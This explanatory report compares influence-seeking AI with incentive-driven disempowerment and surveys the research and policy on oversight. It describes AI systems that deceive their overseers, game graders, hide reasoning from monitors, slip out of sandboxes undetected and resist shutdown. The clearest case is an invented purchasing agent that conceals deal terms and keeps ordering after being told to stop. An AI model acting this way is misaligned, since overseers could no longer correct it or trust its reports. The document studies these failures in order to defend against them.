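# Research and Policy Agendas for Two Kinds of Slow AI Failure: Influence-Seeking Systems and Incentive-Driven Drift

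## What are the two accounts of slow failure?

Slow AI failure is the gradual loss of human control over society as artificial intelligence takes over more of its work and decisions. The economy may grow for years, and most people may be better off for a while, yet they end up unable to change society's direction. This differs from the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which one very capable system surprises its makers and quickly seizes power.

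Researchers have offered two main explanations of how slow failure could happen. In the first, the cause is influence-seeking AI systems, whose behaviour tends to gain or keep power for themselves, including by appearing cooperative while that helps them do so. In the second, ordinary incentives lead firms, states and individuals to replace people with AI because it is cheaper or faster, or because their rivals are doing it, and human influence shrinks as a by-product. This incentive-driven drift doesn't require any AI system to seek power, and it could in principle happen even if every system were perfectly aligned, meaning that it did what its developer or user wanted.

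The difference matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A test that exposes a deceptive system does not give firms a reason to employ people, and job protections will not uncover such a system.

### Flawed objectives and hidden ones

Much of the debate goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes the two problems he considered most important if developers never learn to build systems that try to do what people intend.

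He called the first "You get what you measure". Machine learning tries many variations of a system and keeps those that score better, so it suits goals that somebody can score quickly. Christiano's example is a voter called Bob. A campaign can test many messages and find out which of them get Bob to vote for Alice. But nobody can quickly score how well a system helps Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen that tendency.

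Companies, police forces and legislatures would give their AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. The proxies work at first. Profit tracks value to customers until manipulating customers and capturing regulators pays better. Complaints about the police fall because policing improves, and later because the police suppress complaints. For a time, people notice the problems and patch the proxies. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate that as well, and the automated repairs aim at another measurable target. Christiano doubts there would ever be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

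Clarke (2020) pointed out in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that AI does not directly kill anyone in this story, so it is a permanent catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it. Clarke suggested several reasons why they might not. Each actor gains in the short run by using the flawed systems, influential people profit and lobby against change, and for a long time it is unclear whether the result is bad. Later, society may depend on the systems too heavily to remove them, or the systems may resist removal. Clarke compared this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British left Māori better off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and conflict followed.

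The other problem Christiano describes is influence-seeking. Training searches through an enormous number of policies (ways of turning information into action) and refines the ones that perform well. If the search finds a policy that seeks influence and understands its situation, that policy will score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. It cannot be distinguished by score alone from a policy that honestly pursues the intended goal.

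Christiano did not know how often training would produce such a policy. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, and few match the intended goal, so a broad search might find influence-seeking policies more often. But training modifies systems gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right goal before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to earn a good score. This did not fully reassure him, because a later, more capable system with an imperfect grasp of its goal could improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more, and nothing in training would favour the honest improvement. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. The essay bases these judgements on armchair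 reasoning and contains no experiment.

Influence-seeking behaviour would be hard to remove once present. A developer who gives more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward is rewarding them for seeming so. Any safeguard must draw on knowledge that the influence-seeker lacks, and if the systems reason better than people, people must automate the safeguard, which exposes it to the same problem. Early on, these systems would look useful and harmless, though now and then one would fail badly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano noted that promptly repairing every small failure may leave the world without a medium-sized warning. The final break would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover. It could also happen quietly, for example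 when a general gives an order and nothing happens.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, placed the cause outside the individual system. In his central story, software that helps managers run a company works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't do the same fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another and eventually form a "production web", a group of companies that can operate without outside input. Goods are cheap, and the dismissed workers retire on generous terms. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on those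 companies for their basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are being depleted.

Critch then retold the story twice with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relent or fall behind. He calls the process robust and agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend on who carries out which step, just as a group walking to a restaurant gets there whoever is in front. All three versions involve competitive pressure to produce. Critch wrote them all and could make them end the same way, so they are no evidence that the ending is likely. They do illustrate that correcting one bad company or system would leave the pressure in place.

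*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a later taxonomy that sorts AI harms by who is accountable, places the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group answers for the technology. It divides the story into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, competition leads institutions to hand over control, both by automating their own work and by preferring to deal with other automated firms. Third, people fail to agree on when, or how far, to slow down. Fourth, once the automated companies form a closed loop, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. As a real case of harm for which no single group was responsible, Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse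 the crash.

The companies in the production web run on large, opaque networks that learned their objectives by imitating business leaders. Those objectives turn out to be bad for people, so the production web is not a pure case of drift with obedient machines. Researchers disagree over whether drift could run its full course without such flawed objectives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that each AI system might successfully follow its local instructions while society as a whole moves away from human interests. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" to mean incentive-driven drift across the economy, culture and the state that ends in a permanent loss of human influence. It calls these three "societal systems", meaning large structures that people shape and that shape people's lives. The argument rests on six claims.

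1. Societal systems at present broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
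5. The systems affect one another, so that a company, for example, can turn economic power into influence over its regulators.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to feed themselves.

The second claim includes the idea of implicit alignment, the tendency of a societal system to serve people because it depends on their work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee, which anyone in a rich country with a little money can reliably buy. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas make that possible, mostly for their own gain. They serve coffee drinkers because the drinkers can pay, which is mainly because other people find the drinkers' own work useful.

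If AI does all of this work, including the drinker's job, the supply chain may run better than ever, but the drinker no longer earns wages, and there is less reason for the chain to end in a cup of coffee. This can happen without anyone deciding against coffee drinkers. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for more than a century. People tend to overlook the economy's dependence on their work and spending, perhaps because they have never seen an economy without it.

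Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and ideologies also depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and their officials can refuse an order. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems can fill all these roles, this dependence no longer limits how badly a state or an ideology can treat people. The decline might look like success for a long time, with GDP rising and people living comfortably on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions falls. In the worse version, automated activity outbids people for land and energy.

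*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) examines the same problem through the incentives of powerful actors. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because the investment returns taxes or profits, and because people can threaten a ruler's hold on power. The intelligence curse is the claim that powerful actors will stop investing in people once AI labour replaces them. The name adapts the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals, where building schools earns the government no extra revenue.

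The oil comparison supports only a tendency. Drago and Laine quote a study of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine nevertheless expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil can run out and an oil state still needs people to extract it, staff its ministries and serve in its army.

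### One firm, two failures

Imagine a coffee importer with a few hundred employees that leases an AI purchasing agent to find suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders.

Suppose the agent is influence-seeking. Its developer rewarded it in training for low prices, punctual deliveries and good ratings from managers, and a policy of extending its own influence happened to score as well as an honest one. In its first year it saves the importer a lot of money, so the purchasing director raises the amount it can spend without a signature. It begins to favour suppliers whose ordering software it can direct, and it leaves the side terms of those deals out of its reports. An auditor notices an odd payment. The developer retrains the agent to avoid such payments, and the agent becomes better at avoiding what auditors check. By the third year no employee could rebuild the supply network without it.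 Then a cyberattack disrupts shipping and the director tells the agent to shut down, but it keeps placing purchase orders.

The directors in this story never meant to give up control. They lacked only the knowledge of the side terms. If somebody had found those terms in the second year, the importer could have switched to an honest agent and carried on.

Suppose the same importer uses an agent that obeys perfectly, disclosing every term of every contract and stopping when told to. It saves just as much money, and the importer finds that it needs fewer junior buyers. Because dismissals are unpleasant, the importer stops recruiting instead. Drago and Laine call the process that follows "pyramid replacement", because automation replaces staff from the bottom of the organisation upwards. The next version of the agent works better when junior staff do not interrupt it, and after a bad quarter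 the board dismisses them. Middle managers follow once the agent can handle longer projects. In the end a few executives direct a large number of agents, and some boards may replace the executives too. Drago and Laine call that last stage their most speculative, and they acknowledge that regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow the earlier ones.

Even if the owner wants to keep her buyers, a rival that employs none charges less for the same coffee. The suppliers' own agents also now close deals in seconds and prefer customers who can answer that quickly. If she holds out long enough, the importer fails and the buyers lose their jobs anyway. As other owners make the same choice, former employees have less to spend on coffee, so the importer looks for customers who still have money, and more and more of those are automated firms. The government collects less from wages and more from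 the companies that own the agents. An inspector could check the purchasing agent's records at any point and find nothing wrong.

For the first year or two, an outsider could hardly tell the importers apart, since both have a useful agent and rising profits. Finding the hidden side terms would require examining the agent, while drift would show up in recruitment figures and public accounts. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards similar reliance on AI companies as a sign that the curse was taking hold. That shift alone would be weak evidence, because a change in tax rates could also cause it.

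The failures can also compound. An importer that has dismissed its buyers has nobody left who might notice the side terms.

### Where the accounts point

Christiano's measurement story falls between the two accounts. Its AI systems pursue flawed objectives, so this is an alignment problem that better methods for giving AI hard-to-measure goals would address. But these systems have no hidden plan to gain power, so searching for one would miss the problem. They may deceive people, but only where deception raises the score, as when a policing system buries complaints. The early signs are also closer to those of drift: good statistics, rising incomes and penalties for anyone who slows down. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim, that AI may chase society's existing bad incentives more effectively, describes nearly the same failure, except that the flawed objective belongs to the institution rather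 than the AI. In practice, the measurement failure may also be hard to distinguish from influence-seeking, since Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down and a system that no longer pursues it.

The two accounts' remedies are more compatible than their explanations of the failure. Critch regarded work on the preferences of individual systems and work on competitive pressure as complementary, and arguably both necessary.

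| Account | Where the fault lies | What an observer would see early | Who would have to act | Which intervention follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-seeking AI (Christiano) | In dispositions that training selected | Useful, harmless-looking systems, with an occasional serious failure | AI developers, and whoever tests and supervises their systems | Oversight and tests that can catch a system gaming them |
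| Measurable proxies (Christiano) | In the objectives people give to AI | Improving statistics and a vague public sense that something is wrong | AI developers, and the institutions that set the targets | Training for goals that are hard to measure; better proxies in the meantime |
| Production web (Critch; Critch and Russell) | In competitive pressure to produce | Automated management, very cheap goods, audits that explain little | Regulators in many countries together | Less competitive pressure and more cooperative ways of dealing |
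| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | In institutions' falling dependence on people | Growth alongside a falling labour share and more decisions by AI | Governments acting together, with researchers from many fields | Tracking and strengthening human influence; limits on AI's |
| Intelligence curse (Drago and Laine) | In powerful actors' lost incentive to invest in people | Fewer entry-level jobs; public revenue shifting from wages to AI companies | Governments, and the builders of AI products | AI that keeps people economically useful; stronger democratic institutions |

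## What research does influence-seeking AI call for?

Before people lose control of an influence-seeking system, its graders must score it as highly as an honest system during training. It must then hide what it is doing, as the coffee importer's purchasing agent hid its side terms, and keep hiding it while its owners give it more responsibility. Three lines of research each try to stop it at a different point.

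Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided, often with help from other AI. A manager could use these methods to grade the agent. If the manager understood the side terms, they would give it a lower score, and training would steer it away from such deals. Honesty training rewards the agent for disclosing the terms instead of hiding them. Detection involves looking for signs of deception in the agent's written reasoning, internal activity or behaviour under investigation, so that the importer finds out while it can still switch to another agent.

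### Judging work that people cannot check

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, an automatic check or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader consistently makes the same mistake, training strengthens behaviour that exploits it.

Scalable oversight helps the grader. In critique, a second model lists the flaws in the first model's work and a person checks the list, which is easier than finding the flaws unaided. In AI-assisted grading, a model applies criteria that people wrote to far more work than they could read. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because an opponent can point to the exact step where the argument fails. The importer's director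 could then look at the clause on which the two models disagreed instead of reading every contract.

Debate has helped in some tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Hearing a debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, compared with judges who had no help. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps when the judge struggles to understand the arguments themselves.

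Engels and colleagues (2025) studied that gap in ability in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), so a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. They had models of varying general ability play four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a flaw planted in a program, and a war game. From the results, they estimated how skill at each game rose with general ability. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

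For an overall gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code search and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. These figures come from simple games and a mathematical model, so they don't predict how often a company's oversight would fail. But they suggest that success depends heavily on the task, and that debate suits some tasks much better than others.

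The main weakness of scalable oversight is that it relies on AI helpers being both capable enough and trustworthy. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical practice. If both agents were trained in similar ways, they may share a fault. This is Christiano's worry that an automated safeguard inherits the problem it guards against.

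### Training for honesty

Honesty training tries to make a system tell its overseers what they need to know, including things they could not have found themselves. The best-known experiment is reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception. They wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert action and strategic deception, then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about those principles before acting.

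Schoen and colleagues tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in training and counted covert actions, in which a model withheld or distorted information that people would have wanted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The thirtyfold reduction is large, but part of it may reflect the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and covert actions became rarer when Schoen and colleagues made them more aware of this and more common when they made them less aware. The training also carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training, so a model could learn where honesty earns a good score without becoming more honest elsewhere.

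In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, tried to remove a model's reason to hide misbehaviour. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the score for the answer. The purchasing agent could then list its side terms without penalty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. The method reveals misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it, and someone must still be able to tell an honest report from a dishonest one. Anyone who relied on an AI delegate, a system that advises or bargains for one person, would face the same difficulty.

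### Systems that aim at the grader

Oversight and honesty training both rely on a grader, so both might fail to change a system that has learned to do whatever scores well with the grader, whether or not users or developers want it. This disposition is called reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that it grew during the training of a version of o3.

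Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so they can be told apart only when the two conflict. Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and the developer preferred the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

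If R is the share of programs in which a model uses style A, the measure is:

R(grader prefers A, developer prefers B) − R(grader prefers B, developer prefers A)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to include a second party because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that others would share it, so a model that followed the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

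Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then examined four snapshots of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. Its leanings in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the law, changed comparatively little.

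In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One set of documents portrayed the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. After training on these, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. After training on documents that reversed the two preferences, it did so 9% of the time. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late snapshot and by only about two in the early one. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that gave models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

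The 9% figure is also troubling, because a developer who tested the late snapshot while it expected a reward for honesty would see it keep its word nine times out of ten. The developer would learn little about what it might do under a different grader.

These results cover coding tasks, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The increase was also weaker or uncertain on two of the four main tests. Results for other models varied widely. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training that taught the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless expect reward-seeking to increase, because companies are using more reinforcement learning and tracking the grader helps across many kinds of task.

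Reward-seeking sits between the two accounts of slow failure because it is a fault in the AI, unlike incentive-driven drift, but need not involve a plan to gain power. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which seeks approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The instrumental kind includes Christiano's influence-seeker. Their measurement cannot distinguish the two kinds, because both do what the grader rewards while the grader is present.

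A terminal reward-seeker in the purchasing job would push prices down, and might leave awkward contracts out of its report if managers marked it down for them. It would have no reason to build a supply network it could control after the managers lost their power over it. If the importer began scoring the agent on something closer to what the importer wanted, the reward-seeker's behaviour would improve, whereas an influence-seeker might only change how it hid its aims.

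How much harm the terminal kind does therefore depends on what institutions measure, much as in Christiano's story of flawed proxies. Developers could try to train the disposition away, but the people who set the targets would also need to improve them. The terminal kind can still do harm when the targets are good. Without a grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what people want, and Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the process that awards its score.

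### Reading written reasoning

Detection matters partly because training cannot be trusted to produce the right disposition. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide detection into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. How well these methods work depends on a system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

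One of the simplest methods is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Usually another model reads it and flags suspicious passages for a person or an automatic safeguard. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating on coding tasks, while one given only the model's actions caught 60%. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in the method alongside others, but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could weaken it.

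One such decision is to penalise what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

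A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the penalised run. That run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, and Google uses it to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

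Even if developers avoid that mistake, they will have less reasoning to read if models need to write less of it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the content of that reasoning. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both signs are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

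AISI's tests of new models suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

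Models' control over their written reasoning has also changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little such control and treated this as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when instructed, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not estimate how often models do this without being instructed.

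Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. AISI asked models to get out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a system can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure needs some care because it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about one run in six ended in an undetected exit. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every case in which getting out took the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the decline in reliability would reverse on its own.

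Extra training might reverse some of the loss of monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) proposed an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. This measure requires no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less readable through other training. This is promising for repairing damage that training causes, but a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning may pose a different challenge.

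### Probes and audits

Some of what a model leaves out of its reasoning may still show in its internal activity. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while producing text and returns a score, in this case for deception. To build one, researchers record the model's activity on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive and find the pattern that best separates the two groups.

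In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research built linear probes to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple examples and tested them in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

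Even with that accuracy, most alarms in everyday use would be false if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A deeper problem is that researchers mostly obtain labelled examples by instructing a model to deceive or by placing it in a staged situation, and a system that deceives for its own reasons may produce a different pattern. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged their probes promising but not yet strong enough to be a robust defence.

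Probes have already detected things that models leave out of their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that an internal monitor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic altered the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, which suggests that the pattern influenced what the model did.

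An audit combines several methods to find out what a model is really pursuing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether this could work by planting an objective in a model and asking other researchers to find it. The model first learned from invented documents that the systems that score AI answers have odd biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited biases that it had learned about but not been trained to exploit, so the planted objective was a form of reward-seeking.

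Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the team that failed could only converse with the model. An outside auditor with the same limited access might therefore miss a hidden objective, so the usefulness of a law requiring testing would depend on the access it secures. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, which gave the successful teams an advantage that real auditors may lack. Such documents would not exist if influence-seeking arose by accident.

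Audits by skilled people are also slow. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes AI agents built to do the same work. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents increased this to 42%. Automation reduces the human work in auditing, but it again raises the question of whether the auditing agents can be trusted.

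### When a model recognises a test

Most of these experiments place a model in an artificial situation and assume that it would behave similarly in a real one. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. 凤凰网科技 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of a pre-release AISI test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching.

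Schoen and colleagues' experiment showed that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour, although a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result. If deceptive models pass more often because they recognise a test, the test can become almost uninformative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive. If an honest model passes the test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 50% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 5%. If the deceptive model usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%.

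This problem is especially awkward for tests of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with users because they expected a grader to reward them for it, which made reward-seeking look like loyalty. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training documents, since a grader's preference stated in the prompt would have been easier to recognise as part of a test.

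Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, even when the model has concluded that the situation isn't real. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

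## What rules does influence-seeking AI call for?

Oversight and audits protect the public only if developers carry them out and act on the results. Developers may be reluctant to do so because testing takes time while rivals release their models, and bad results are embarrassing. Most rules aimed at influence-seeking AI therefore require developers to look for dangerous behaviour and report their findings to others.

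The main policy instruments follow from the research. Evaluations before release test for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which risks it will test for and what it will do if a model fails, which commits it before the results are in. Outside evaluators can repeat tests that the developer would like to pass, but how much they find depends on their access to the model, as Anthropic's auditing experiment showed. Incident reports cover models that pass their tests and misbehave later, a growing concern as models get better at recognising tests. Whistleblower protection lets employees reveal what a company does not disclose. The power to restrict a model lets a government act on this information.

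### Disclosure in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check. They see the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since regulating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

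Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers several ways this could happen, including loss of control, a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and a model committing serious crimes autonomously.

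Developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, including whether any outside evaluators took part, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Every three months, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, because a model can do harm before release. Developers also may not lie about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

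Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, under the statutory text published by CounselStack. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
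- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring

The fourth kind comes closest to influence-seeking and is the only one that doesn't require harm to have happened. But *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the deception must increase catastrophic risk, so a developer could decide that a particular lie was too minor to report.

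SB 53 also allows whistleblowers to take information to the state's attorney general. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. That is a serious weakness in a law that relies so heavily on companies' disclosures about themselves.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them with California's. In late 2025, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that New York's law closed a loophole in California's. New York's law counted an incident as reportable if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the theft of a model's weights could qualify before anyone was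 hurt.

### Powers to inspect and block

The European Union's AI Act goes further than disclosure by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of annual revenue.

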